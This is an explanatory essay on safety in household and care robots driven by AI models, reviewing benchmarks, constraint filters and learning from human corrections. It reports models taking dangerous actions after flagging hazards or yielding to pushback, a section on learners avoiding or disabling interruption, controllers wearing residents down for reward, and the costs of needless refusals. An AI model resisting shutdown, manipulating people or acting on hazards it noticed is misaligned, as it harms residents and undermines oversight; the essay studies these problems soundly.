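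A robot with a vision-language-action model has no list of named operations to check. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with three parts. A visual encoder turns camera images into numbers, a language model combines them with the instruction, and a decoder converts the result into movements of the arm or gripper. Most of these models learn by copying human demonstrations and are scored on how closely they match the demonstrator's movements, so training doesn't directly teach them when to leave a task undone. Some also produce a batch of movements from a single observation, so if a child reaches in halfway through, the model won't respond until the next batch.

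### Where a hazard slips through

*SAFEMIND* (2025) divides the process from instruction to action into four stages and tests each with its own tasks. The test set has 5,558 samples, each pairing an instruction with an AI-generated picture. GPT-4, a language model, judges whether the agent's steps broke a safety constraint. The table compares GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on its own and inside an agent with added safety checks.

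| Stage | Example of a hazard | Safe responses, GPT-4o alone | Safe responses, with added checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | "Pour hot water near the dog" | 10.3% | 58.1% |
| Looking at the room | The user wants the microwave on, but a cat is inside | 19.1% | 72.8% |
| Planning the steps | The stove goes on before there is water in the pot | 61.1% | 78.5% |
| Choosing each action | The instruction says to add oil within two steps of lighting the stove | 89.7% | 92.5% |

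In the last row, the instruction states the safety rule. GPT-4o followed such rules most of the time but rarely supplied one that was missing. The added checks look up relevant warnings in a list and compare them with the plan and each action. The researchers wrote that list from 300 of the benchmark's tasks and tested the agent on the rest. The gain therefore shows that written warnings help with similar hazards, but it is weaker evidence about dangers that nobody has written down.

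### Dangerous requests and dangerous rooms

An agent that refuses to pour hot water near a dog may still turn on a microwave with a cat inside. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) defines the difference formally:

danger in the request: h(I, K) = 1

danger in the room: h(I, K) = 0, but h(I, K, O) = 1

I is the instruction, K is the agent's general knowledge and O is what it observes. The value of h is 1 if that information is enough to conclude that the action is unsafe. For example, the instruction "turn on the switch" sounds harmless until the agent observes that the switch powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk.

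SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test with 450 hazardous tasks in simulated homes, mainly covers requests that are themselves dangerous. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the agents refused only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. The most cautious agent, which ran on GPT-4, refused 10%. Another agent refused 7% and caused the dangerous result in 51% of cases, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026).

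Those figures describe early agents. Newer models refuse far more often in conversation, but much of the improvement disappears when they control a robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a 2026 simulation in which seven leading models refused 73% of harmful robot instructions when a user gave them as text requests. The models refused 25% when they wrote a control program, and 18–19% when they commanded the arm's position or joints directly. The tasks differ from SafeAgentBench's, so the rise from 10% to 18% doesn't measure progress.

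*Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, four unsafe instructions. On three of the four, no model refused more than 5% of the time. However, these instructions partly test perception. One told the robot to put "the black brick" into a pot of water, and only the camera could show that the brick was a lithium power bank. The refusal rate therefore doesn't distinguish between a model that missed the danger and one that ignored it.

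### Noticing a danger when nobody mentions it

*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice danger by showing them the same picture with two instructions. One picture shows a living room with a candle, a lighter, a coffee table and curtains at the window. Lighting the candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and moving it to the windowsill could set fire to the curtains. The model must judge both instructions correctly to pass.

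Across 1,512 pairs, the 13 main models passed 24.1% on average, close to the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each verdict. The models tended to approve instructions rather than guess. They approved 88.1% of the safe instructions and caught only 30.1% of the unsafe ones, so their usual mistake was to approve both instructions in a pair. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 15.7% of pairs, and the best of the 13 passed 38.6%.

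The test also leaves out some of the dangers that matter most in a frail person's home. Experts scored each hazard from 1 to 5 for severity and for likelihood, multiplied the two scores, and discarded any hazard below 9. A fatal accident with the lowest likelihood scores 5 (5 × 1), so the test omits it.

Models do much better with a written description than with a picture. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether nine models could judge the safety of single actions, such as wiping a stove burner that might be hot. It then tested their complete plans for 243 household tasks, in scenes with an average of 96 objects and 12 possible hazards. A program ran each plan and checked for hazards at every step and at the end. The guidance given to the models was worked examples, written safety advice, a request to review their own plans, or a combination of these.

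| Model | Dangerous actions caught | Safe actions allowed | Tasks finished safely without guidance | Tasks finished safely with the best guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 99.2% | 77.3% | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 96.4% | 78.6% | 25.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 84.0% | 25.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 93.4% | 15.6% | 31.3% |

The difference in prompts is a more likely cause of Gemini's drop than small errors adding up over a long plan. The single-action test told the model to think about safety, and it identified hazards well, whereas the unguided planning test just gave it a task. Small errors can't explain the drop because if Gemini had caught each of 12 hazards with a probability of 99.2%, about 91% of its plans would have been free of hazards, but without guidance only 37% were.

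CAPSafe counts a dirty plate or an open cupboard as a hazard, as well as metal in a microwave, so these percentages don't measure injuries. But GPT-5-mini and Claude triggered about 15% of the hazards in the second-highest severity group. All the models in the table date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

### Seeing the danger and going ahead

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on current models, testing six of them on 11 tasks in a laboratory and a family kitchen. Every instruction is harmless, and the danger comes from the scene. In one task, a user wants the chopping board and asks the robot to move a knife, but the only free space is a child's toy box. In another, someone tells the robot to put down a can of flammable aerosol while it is holding the can over a hob it has just switched on.

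Alt gave the models each task in six forms. These range from a chat question about what an imaginary robot should do to controlling a simulated arm, where the model receives camera images and issues one command at a time. Every form contains the information needed to spot the hazard. If the model declines, a scripted operator pushes back up to three times, first with reassurance, then with a claim of authority, and finally by complaining about the consequences of not doing the task.

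Overall, the models took the dangerous action in 14% of chat episodes and 47% of episodes with the simulated arm. The increase came from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80% and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% in all six forms, and the two GPT models never exceeded 10%. This difference matters for privacy as well as safety, because a household that doesn't want to send video of a bedroom to a company's servers needs a model that runs at home, usually an open-weight one.

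In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before it acted. The figure was 55% when the model controlled the robot step by step, though part of that drop may be because the researcher's classifier had less of the model's output to read. Models also gave in to pushback about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat. This matters in care settings because a resident with dementia might well sincerely insist that a pan on the hob is fine.

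The low rates for the GPT models don't settle how they would behave on a real robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports a separate test in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a physical arm and completed the harmful outcome in all five tasks, with one trial each. Five trials are few, but if the model behaved dangerously only 10% of the time, the chance of five out of five would be one in 100,000. The tasks in the two tests must therefore have differed in some way that matters. The type of command may explain the difference, since SayDo's robot offers ready-made skills such as "pick" and "place", and models refuse less often when they control movements more directly. Running the same tasks with both types of command would test this.

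### What a needless refusal costs

An agent that refused every action would get a perfect score for avoiding danger but be useless. Half of the actions in the CAPSafe test were dangerous, but nearly all actions in a home are safe, so needless refusals could build up quickly. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 actions are dangerous. At the rates in the table, Gemini-3-pro would stop all or nearly all of the 10, along with about 225 safe actions. Qwen3-32B would stop about nine dangerous actions and 65 safe ones. Gemini-3-pro would therefore prevent less than one more dangerous action than Qwen3-32B, while refusing about 160 more safe ones.

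Needless refusals can also cause harm. If a robot won't heat the soup, a resident who is unsteady on her feet may stand at the stove and heat it herself. People who are refused needlessly several times a day will also learn to argue with the robot or switch off the hazard check.

*PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 17 acted scenes filmed in a home, only three of which required the system to act. One of the three was a fall, which the system had to distinguish from a yoga pose. A program that never acted would have scored 82% for accuracy. Nine set-ups using AI models that process images, speech or both almost never acted either. Eight of them carried out none of the three necessary actions, and all nine missed the fall. Three scenes are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the models were fairly small, but the result shows why a useless system can still have a high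 accuracy score.

The researchers suggest using a motion sensor to detect possible falls and an AI model to screen out false alarms. In their test, that model would have cancelled the one real alarm or waited for an answer from someone lying on the floor. It would be safer to send the alarm unless the person quickly says they are all right.

A good test should also reward responses between obeying and refusing. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) scores whether a model carries on, changes its approach or asks a person for help. In *SAFEMIND*'s tasks set in a dangerous room, the agent with added checks avoided the hazard in 72.8% of cases, but it both avoided the hazard and completed the job in only 59.8%.

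### Rules written by a model and enforced by a filter

If a model can name a hazard and then act anyway, one remedy is to let it do the naming and give a separate component control of the movement. Engineers call the resulting rules semantic constraints, because they depend on what things are as well as where they are. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, built a caregiving system of this kind called E²-CARE. It works as follows:

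1. Cameras build a map of the room that records each object, each person and each part of the robot, including any tool it holds.
2. A planner breaks the task into skills, such as cutting or bringing a spoon to someone's mouth.
3. For each skill, a language model writes constraints that suit the situation. If the person is watching television while eating, one constraint keeps the arm out of the space between them and the screen.
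4. A safety filter based on control barrier functions adjusts each movement to respect the constraints.

The language model takes about two seconds to write the constraints, so it writes them once per skill. The filter takes well under a thousandth of a second and can run continuously while the robot moves.

The system's hard constraints, such as staying at least 10 cm from a person while cutting, are set in advance, and the filter must always enforce them. The constraints that the language model writes are soft, so the filter may relax them if it can't satisfy every constraint at once. This prevents a mistaken rule from freezing the robot, but it also weakens some rules that matter for safety. The hard constraints that Wu and colleagues list for cutting don't include the direction of the blade, so keeping the knife pointed away from a person appears to be a soft constraint.

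The team tested the system in 130 simulated homes, 30 of which had equipment such as hospital beds and hoists. The score is the share of time steps in which the robot satisfied every constraint. SemanticSafe, an earlier method, also derives rules from meaning but works from a plain list of objects. The last column shows results for a filter that applies the same fixed limits in every situation.

| Task and situation | E²-CARE | E²-CARE with perfect perception | SemanticSafe | Fixed limits |
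|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding, person watching television | 96.1% | 100.0% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| Feeding at a table with others | 90.0% | 95.2% | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| Cooking near the person | 92.0% | 100.0% | 72.0% | 69.2% |
| Cooking with a carer present | 82.8% | 89.1% | 59.4% | 45.8% |
| Bathing in a bathtub chair | 75.2% | 83.1% | 55.8% | 54.6% |
| Bathing in bed | 65.9% | 73.5% | 42.5% | 43.7% |
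| Combing hair, person watching television | 87.0% | 96.6% | 65.4% | 59.8% |
| Combing hair, person talking to a carer | 85.3% | 95.7% | 55.3% | 47.3% |

Without constraints suited to the situation, the robot scored between 31% and 46%. Wu and colleagues report 82.8–96.1% for their own system, but that range excludes bathing, the task in which a robot touches the most bare skin. During a bed bath, the robot broke at least one constraint for about 20 seconds of every minute. Perfect perception would reduce this only to about 16 seconds, so better cameras alone wouldn't solve the problem. The score also gives equal weight to blocking a view of the television and pointing a knife at someone, so it doesn't measure how dangerous the violations were.

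The comparison with SemanticSafe shows that a bad constraint can be as disruptive as a needless refusal. SemanticSafe often invented constraints that the robot couldn't satisfy together, so the robot stopped at an unnecessary barrier. E²-CARE made fewer such mistakes but still made some. Given a perfect map of the room, with no camera errors, its language model found 89–95% of the constraints that human annotators considered necessary, missing roughly one in 12. Of the constraints it wrote, 86–91% were valid.

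The team also tested feeding and meal preparation with real robot arms and five volunteers per scenario, aged 20 to 26. Volunteers who were fed at a shared table rated the full system as safer and more appropriate than one without the adapted constraints. These ratings are weak evidence of how safe a frail person would be.

### The case for "open-world safety"

Tsai and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in October 2026 that household robots need safeguards that still work in situations nobody prepared the robots for. They call this open-world safety, and it requires a robot to keep people, animals and property safe even when it can't finish its task. Their paper reports no new experiments and argues from imagined examples, which other research can partly test.

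In the first example, someone asks a robot to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught round the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm has a clear path and never touches the pitcher, but the cord drags the pitcher off the table. A filter that measures the distance between the arm and the pitcher would allow every movement. Tsai and colleagues want the robot to treat the cord's position as unknown until it has checked, by looking from another angle or asking the user.

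Some evidence supports their view that misreading the scene is a weak point. In 30 trials of a four-legged robot that worked out safety rules from its camera, the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or misplacing a boundary, and none came from crossing a correct boundary. SayDo points to a different weakness, since most of its unsafe episodes followed a warning from the model itself. Better recognition wouldn't prevent those episodes, but another Berkeley proposal might. It would store safety requirements separately from the current task and have a component outside the model check who may change them, so that an insistent user couldn't cancel a requirement just by repeating the request.

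In the second example, the robot has used a dark cloth to wipe up paint. Another request interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth, and later someone asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and the robot's records may list it as cleaned. Tsai and colleagues argue that the robot should not use the cloth until it has checked that this particular cloth is free of paint. In a care home, using a cloth that only looks clean could spread an infection from a commode to a bedside table.

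SayDo gives this argument strong but narrow support. In one of its laboratory tasks, the robot knocks over a bacterial culture and is then told to put the tube, which is standing in the spill, into a rack. With the simulated arm, the models went ahead in 39 of 40 episodes, although the robot itself had caused the hazard. CAPSafe found a related weakness in Gemini, its strongest model. In 62% of Gemini's unsafe tasks, the only hazards were ones it left behind at the end, such as an appliance still running.

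In the third example, a robot is carrying a full container of water when a person steps into its path. Its usual emergency stop works well with an empty container, but with a full one it throws water towards the person. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water's surface by 22.3 degrees and spilling water. When the controller accounted for the liquid's movement, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the surface tilted by 5.3 degrees.

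The gentler stop needs more room. An arm slowing steadily from 0.5 m/s travels about 22 cm in the gentler stop and 18 cm in the harder one. A robot carrying hot tea therefore has to start braking sooner than one carrying an empty cup, and it has to know which it is holding before anyone steps in front of it. The measurements come from a single movement of a fixed arm, so they show that a harder stop can be worse, but not how often this would happen with a robot that moves around a home.

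Refusing a task partway through raises the same difficulty, because a robot that rejects an instruction while holding a pan of hot oil still has to put the pan down safely. Tsai and colleagues use the term "safe non-completion" for failing the task but leaving everything in a safe state. The benchmarks above that score a refusal as safe do not measure whether a robot holding a real load then leaves everything in a safe state.

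The GPT models' low rates of dangerous action in SayDo lend some support to the objection that more capable models will solve these problems without special protection. But both models also declined an earlier, harmless task in every step-by-step episode of the spill scenario, so they were safer partly because they did less. Tsai and colleagues reply that even a very capable robot will sometimes reach the limit of what it can do, and must still be able to set down the hot drink when that happens.

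## How should a system learn from people's reactions to its own actions?

A robot can obey every limit on speed and force and still leave a person's walking frame on the side of the bed they can't reach. The robot can't tell from its sensor readings that this was a mistake, so it has to work out whether it did the right thing from the person's reaction, which may be to call out, push the robot back or say nothing.

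### What each reaction measures

| Reaction | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Switch or dial | Someone wanted a different setting enough to change it | A person who can't reach the switch leaves no record |
| Push on a robot arm | When and in which direction someone moved it | Grabbing the arm for balance looks like a correction |
| Speech | Sometimes a reason, such as "keep away from the plug" | The microphone mishears, or the person is being polite |
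| Sensed behaviour, such as waking or leaving the room | A change in what the person did | The change may have nothing to do with the device |
| Silence | Nobody sent a correction | Contentment, sleep, confusion and giving up look the same |

Even a clear override may not reflect what the resident wants. For example, a care worker who has been lifting people all morning may feel warm and turn the heating down. If the controller treats every adjustment as the resident's preference, it will wrongly learn that an 88-year-old resident likes a cold room.

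### How much silence is worth

Most trials end without a reaction, so a system's treatment of silence largely decides what it learns. Suppose a controller tries a new setting and there is an even chance that the resident dislikes it. The resident never complains about a good setting and objects to a bad one with probability p each time. After n silent trials, Bayes' rule gives:

chance that the resident dislikes the setting = (1 − p)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − p)ⁿ)

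If someone objects to 90% of bad settings, (1 − p)⁵ is 0.00001, so five trials without an objection make it almost certain that the setting is not bad. If they object to only 20%, (1 − p)⁵ is 0.33, and the chance that the setting is bad is still 0.33 / 1.33, or about 25%.

| Share of bad settings the person objects to | Chance of dislike after five silent trials | Silent trials needed to bring it below 1% |
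|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.001% | 2 |
| 50% | 3% | 7 |
| 20% | 25% | 21 |
| 5% | 44% | 90 |
| 0% | 50% | No number is enough |

A controller rarely has enough information to determine which row applies. If there is a one-in-ten chance that this resident never objects to anything, the chance of dislike stays above 9% no matter how many nights pass without an objection. The formula also treats the trials as independent. Five nights without an objection are much weaker evidence if the resident took a sleeping tablet on all five.

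Healthy adults also withhold corrections. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm putting coloured shapes into matching holes. Unaided, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of trials for some participants and 25% for others. People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the worse robot and give the better one corrections it didn't need, although the researchers had expected them to trust the better robot too much and miss its mistakes. They did this even though the researchers had told them that the robot was learning and that its successes would earn them a bonus. A robot that still performs a task badly may therefore receive fewer corrections per mistake than one that has nearly mastered it.

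If nobody was watching a trial, a home system should record the lack of reaction as missing data, not as approval. *Parenting* (2019) describes a method in which a person judges clips of a learner's behaviour, and notes that the method gives no signal when nobody is watching. In a simulated grid, the learner kept to its best route in 96 of 100 runs after the supervisor left, and ran into a wall in the other four.

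For people with dementia or limited speech, p may be close to zero and may change from hour to hour, so the system should never widen the safe set for them based on silence alone. ACHE broke this rule when it made a dimmer light normal after enough uncorrected tests, which was tolerable only because its resident could complain. Other evidence might be a carer's morning check, a record of restless sleep, or an answer to a plain question. An objection needs no other evidence, so if someone who seldom speaks pushes the blanket away once, the system should stop and let a person find out why.

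### Telling an effect from a coincidence

If the blinds open at 6:55 and the resident gets up at 7:00, the controller may conclude that the blinds were the reason, even if the resident has got up at seven for forty years. To learn whether the blinds make a difference, it has to choose at random which mornings to open them, then compare those mornings with the ones when it did nothing. Otherwise it might open them mainly on sunny days and mistake the effect of the weather for the effect of the blinds.

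Random tests should use small changes that are already inside the safe set, but the effects of small changes take a long time to detect. Suppose a resident wakes on 30% of nights, and half a degree less heating raises this to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the controller needs about 160 nights with the change and 160 without, which is most of a year. Detecting an effect half as large would take more than three years, by which time the resident's health will probably have changed.

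A controller cannot learn about rare harms from people's reactions in a single home, because such harms happen too seldom. It should not, for example, experiment to find out whether a darker corridor raises the rate of falls from one a year to two. Makers could get an answer sooner by pooling data from hundreds of homes, but it would be an average, and a change that suits most households may still hurt the frailest people.

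Delayed reactions make the comparison harder. After a cold night, a person may skip breakfast or be in a bad mood the following afternoon, when the heating is already back to normal. The designer can decide in advance how long to watch for effects and run each setting for several days, with a gap before the next. This reduces overlap between tests but makes them slower.

With several residents, the system also needs to identify whose reaction it has observed. Suppose one person likes 21 °C and can walk to the dial, while another likes 23 °C and can't. A controller that counts overrides will settle on 21 °C and record both people as comfortable. The system should keep a separate record for each person where it can, and apply the highest minimum temperature required by anyone in the room.

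### Judging a home by what happened in it

Rocher, Tigli and colleagues (2020), in *Overview and Challenges of Ambient Systems*, argue that designers can't fully predict what sensors and actuators will do in a home, because windows open, batteries run down, and people add or remove devices. They propose measuring a system's effectiveness in place, meaning how well its effects match its purposes.

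They distinguish this from efficiency with the example of a car that uses only five litres of petrol per 100 km but arrives in Bordeaux when the driver wanted Paris. A heating controller can fail in the same way, using very little gas while the resident spends every evening in bed to keep warm.

Some of the same researchers tested the idea in a smart home with 54 connected devices. Rocher, Lavirotte and colleagues (2021), in *An IOHMM-Based Framework to Investigate Drift in Effectiveness of IoT-Based Systems*, used a microphone and the on-off status of a television and a smart speaker. It worked as follows:

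1. An algorithm grouped recordings of normal operation into three kinds of sound: silence, television and speaker.
2. It learned which device status normally led from one kind of sound to another. The television and speaker were never on together, as the residents wanted.
3. It processed later recordings and drew a graph of the differences, with unexpected sounds and changes in red.

The graph showed two problems. The television and speaker had been playing at once, and an unknown sound had appeared, which came from a new robot vacuum cleaner. Detecting the first problem required the device status, because the algorithm classified the mixed audio from the microphone as a rapid alternation between known sounds. To judge its own effects, a system therefore needs a record of its actions as well as of what happened. The same record is useful for audits.

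The algorithm marked the vacuum cleaner and the overlapping sound in the same colour, although only one was welcome, so a person still had to decide which. The test also covered only one home and one kind of effect, and detecting a sound is much easier than measuring whether a resident feels safe.

A more basic objection is that measurement comes after the action, so it can't protect the first person harmed by an unexpected effect. Rocher and colleagues sensibly present measurement as an addition to testing and verification. A system needs to predict a trial's effects to decide whether it is safe enough to run, then measure them to check the prediction.

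### When a system learns to avoid correction

An override usually lowers a learning system's score, so the system may raise its score by preventing overrides. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. Half the time it rains, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Going outside therefore earns about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner values the outdoor work more.

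If an owner stops a robot whenever it vacuums near the bed, the robot could score better by vacuuming there while the owner is in the bath. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a simulated test in which the learner can take a longer path to a button that disables its interruption mechanism. That path earns the highest reward.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't stop it from learning the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether a learner has this property can depend on a detail of its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

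Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. When a person stops the robot, the next action it takes is the forced one. Sarsa therefore includes the interruption in its estimate, but Q-learning doesn't. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by having it use the action the robot would have chosen itself. They leave open whether every algorithm that adjusts a policy directly, as many robot-learning methods do, can be repaired as easily.

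Their proof requires the stop button to fail sometimes early in training, so that the learner still explores enough. In one version that satisfies the proof, a press takes effect with probability 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner has been in that situation. After 100 visits, one press in ten would still do nothing. A household robot should stop every time someone presses the button, even though its maker then loses the guarantee that it will learn the best policy.

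*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to several learners and warns that interrupting them may change the joint policy they learn. For example, if a resident keeps stopping the vacuum cleaner, the lighting controller may learn a pattern that works only while the vacuum cleaner is off.

Safe interruptibility conflicts with learning from overrides. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already written the correct reward, so the robot has nothing to learn about the task from an interruption. In a home, an override is often the only sign that the reward is wrong. A robot can handle both cases if it has separate channels for them. The stop button halts the robot without changing its value estimates. A complaint, given by voice or on a screen, changes the reward or adds a constraint. After a stop, the robot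 could later ask what went wrong, and a carer can answer if the resident can't.

A system that learns only from human judgements has less incentive to resist being stopped, because people would not approve a clip of it doing so. In 100 runs of the *Parenting* experiments, the learner never pressed the button that prevented interruption. But those runs took place in a small grid, with a supervisor who always recognised attempts to avoid being stopped. A relative glancing at a video of a vacuum cleaner in an empty bedroom might not realise that it had gone there to avoid being switched off.

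### When the person changes instead

A controller can also reduce complaints by wearing the resident down. Suppose a cooler bedroom saves €1 a night and the controller receives a €3 penalty for each complaint. The resident complains on each of the first ten nights and then gives up. Over a 160-night winter the controller gains €160 and loses €30, so if it plans for the whole winter, it will keep the bedroom cool despite the complaints. It can learn to do this from the drop in complaints after the tenth night, without any concept of giving up.

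People can give up, but their preferences can also change. If a robot makes tea faster than its owner can, she may stop wanting to make it herself, and after a few months she may no longer be able to. The robot's records will show a growing number of requests and no complaints. Researchers call this induced preference change. The robot's policy alters what the person wants, then earns its reward by satisfying the new preference.

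One remedy is to score each day separately. In the heating example, every night with a complaint then scores €1 − €3 = −€2, so the controller returns to the warmer setting. This removes the reward for persistence, but a controller scored this way can still wear someone down by accident if it repeats its tests often enough.

Another approach is to judge later actions by the wishes the person had at the start. That would protect the tea-maker, but it would also hold people to preferences they have good reason to drop. Someone recovering from a stroke may want less help in June than in January. A third approach compares the person's wishes with a forecast of what those wishes would have been without the system. It allows for recovery and ageing, but nobody can observe how the resident would have lived without the robot. Switching the system off on occasional days would give some evidence, for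 people who can manage safely without it.

None of these remedies provides a neutral starting point. Physiotherapists deliberately change what their patients want to attempt, and families do it constantly. A designer can reasonably demand that the person would have agreed to the change beforehand, and that the system receive no reward for causing it.

### Penalties for side effects

Harm to somebody's independence is an example of a side effect, a change that the task didn't call for. A designer can subtract a penalty for such changes:

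score = task reward − λ × size of the change compared with doing nothing

The number λ sets how cautious the robot is. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure the change, including two that don't require a list of everything that could go wrong. Relative reachability penalises the robot for losing the ability to bring about situations it could have brought about if it had done nothing. Attainable utility preservation gives the robot a set of extra goals and penalises any change, up or down, in how well it could achieve them.

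Both, however, measure what the robot can do. If it moves a walking frame across the room to clean the carpet, the penalty is small because it can easily bring the frame back, but the owner may be unable to leave her chair in the meantime. A penalty based on her abilities would work better. Suppose she can reach five rooms with the frame beside her and one without it. With λ at 0.5 and one point per room, the penalty for moving the frame is 0.5 × 4 = 2 points, which is more than the reward of 1 for a clean carpet. The robot would do better to clean that patch while she is out walking with the frame.

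Comparing the room with how it would be if the robot had done nothing also causes problems. A robot that has warmed a freezing bedroom could reduce its penalty by opening the window to let the room cool again. If the designer compares the room with its starting state instead, the robot may interfere with changes other people make, such as a resident taking the last biscuit from a plate. If a resident has fallen, doing nothing is the worst option, so a call for help must be exempt from the penalty. The penalty weight λ must be low enough for the robot to be useful but high enough for the penalty to affect its behaviour, and the only way to find such a value is to test it on tasks where people already know which effects matter.

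### Learning from a hand on the arm

A physical correction contains more information than a complaint because it shows a better movement as well as rejecting the robot's own. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied when people step in, using 3,585 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm sorting shapes. Combining the timing of a correction with the first tug on the gripper helped a model infer where the person wanted the shape to go. The timing added nothing once the person had let go, since the gripper was already close to the right hole.

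Many people waited until the robot's movement was almost over before correcting it. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, could use only the 876 corrections from the first 90% of a movement, which suggests that most came in the last tenth. That delay does no harm when the robot is dropping a block into a hole, but it matters when the robot is bringing a spoon to someone's face, because the danger is in the last tenth of the movement.

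Wang turns each correction into two kinds of comparison:

- The corrected movement is better than the one that the robot had planned.
- In the moments before the person stepped in, each step was worse than the one before it.

A neural network then learns a value for each moment that fits these comparisons. This requires only that the correction was an improvement, not that it was perfect. Comparisons from after the correction were especially good for inferring the goal, and those from before it were best for forecasting when the person would step in. In one set of tests, the forecasts were wrong by 0.94 seconds on average. The full method worked about as well on people whose corrections it hadn't trained on.

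A robot could use such a forecast to slow down before anyone has to grab it. But an arm moving at 0.14 m/s, the limit calculated earlier for contact with the face, covers 13 cm in 0.94 seconds. Wang hasn't yet used the learned values to control a robot. The 120 participants came from a university community, and their timing may be a poor guide to that of someone with slow reactions.

When people correct a robot in words, they can give a reason that a push doesn't convey. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people typed corrections, and the robot updated its reward after each one. By the end of a sequence, it had learned the intended preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The researchers had assigned these preferences in advance, so the study didn't test whether people can put their own into words. Participants watched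 a simulation for safety, because some of the methods compared made the arm move erratically.

#### Corrections as a limit on learning

Copying every correction exactly would teach a robot its helper's slips as well. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, use corrections to limit what the robot may learn. A vision-language-action model, which stays fixed, proposes a movement, and a small learned policy adjusts it. A separate network predicts how a person would correct the proposal and how much such corrections vary in each direction. The learner must keep this average small:

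average over all directions of (distance from the predicted correction / spread of corrections)²

Suppose a robot is plugging in a phone. People's sideways corrections agree to within 1 mm, while their vertical corrections vary by 5 mm. A 3 mm error adds (3/1)² = 9 to the robot's penalty if it is sideways and (3/5)² = 0.36 if it is vertical. The robot therefore stays close to human practice where people agree and has room to improve on it elsewhere.

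The team compared BEE with RLT, an earlier method that trains on human corrections without accounting for how consistent they are. Both methods had the same amount of practice data.

| Task | Success before practice | Success with RLT | Success with BEE | Human intervention rate, RLT and BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone | 90% | 58% | 100% | 22.5% and 12.2% |
| Hang up a snack packet | 0% | 22% | 85% | 62.1% and 17.0% |
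| Align a cloth on a frame | 37% | 73% | 90% | 85.3% and 65.3% |
| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 77% | 90% | 26.2% and 27.4% |

After the drop from 90% to 58%, RLT eventually reached 97% on the phone task, but it needed about three times as much data. A robot that learns from its owner can thus perform worse halfway through learning than on the day it arrived, while the owner is using it. Keeping the old policy in use until the new one performs better in tests would avoid this.

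BEE's central idea could also fail in a care setting. It gives the robot the most freedom where people's corrections vary, because it assumes they don't mind what the robot does there. If a resident has a tremor, her corrections will vary in every direction, including those she cares about most. What the robot learns from her must therefore not change its fixed limits on speed and force.

In *π∗0.6*, Physical Intelligence (2025) trained a robot on demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections from experts who took over by remote control. The resulting model folded laundry in real homes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the training more than doubled the amount of work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. This is good evidence that robots can learn from corrections outside a laboratory, but a resident with arthritis can't be expected to correct a robot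 as well or as often as these experts did.

### Who gives permission

The system has to ask before some actions because a reaction would come too late. For *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), Lee, Seo and colleagues interviewed four people in their seventies and eighties about a cabinet with motorised drawers and a cart that carries things around the home. After watching videos of both, participants often wanted the furniture to ask before closing a drawer or moving. One wanted to hear in advance where the cart would go, and another wanted to adjust the drawers' speed to avoid being startled.

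The four participants didn't want to be asked every time, and all of them welcomed a cart that came by itself when both their hands were full. Four people's reactions to videos can't show what most older people would want after a month with the real furniture, but they suggest that the need for permission should depend on the situation.

Constant questions are a burden. If ten devices each ask two questions a day, the resident has to answer 7,300 a year. Rocher and colleagues cite research linking streams of notifications to overload and stress, which can lead people to abandon a system. Someone tired of questions may also say yes to all of them, and the system then learns no more from the answers than it would from silence.

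A simple rule is for the system to ask first when the chance of an objection, multiplied by the harm of acting wrongly, exceeds the trouble of answering. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a resident would object to a dimmer reading lamp, and turning it back up takes a minute. The expected loss is six seconds, less than the time it takes to answer a question. The system should ask before moving an armchair, though, because even a 1% chance that someone is about to sit in it justifies any number of interruptions. Residents could give standing permission for a range of lamp settings and still require the system to ask every time before moving the chair.

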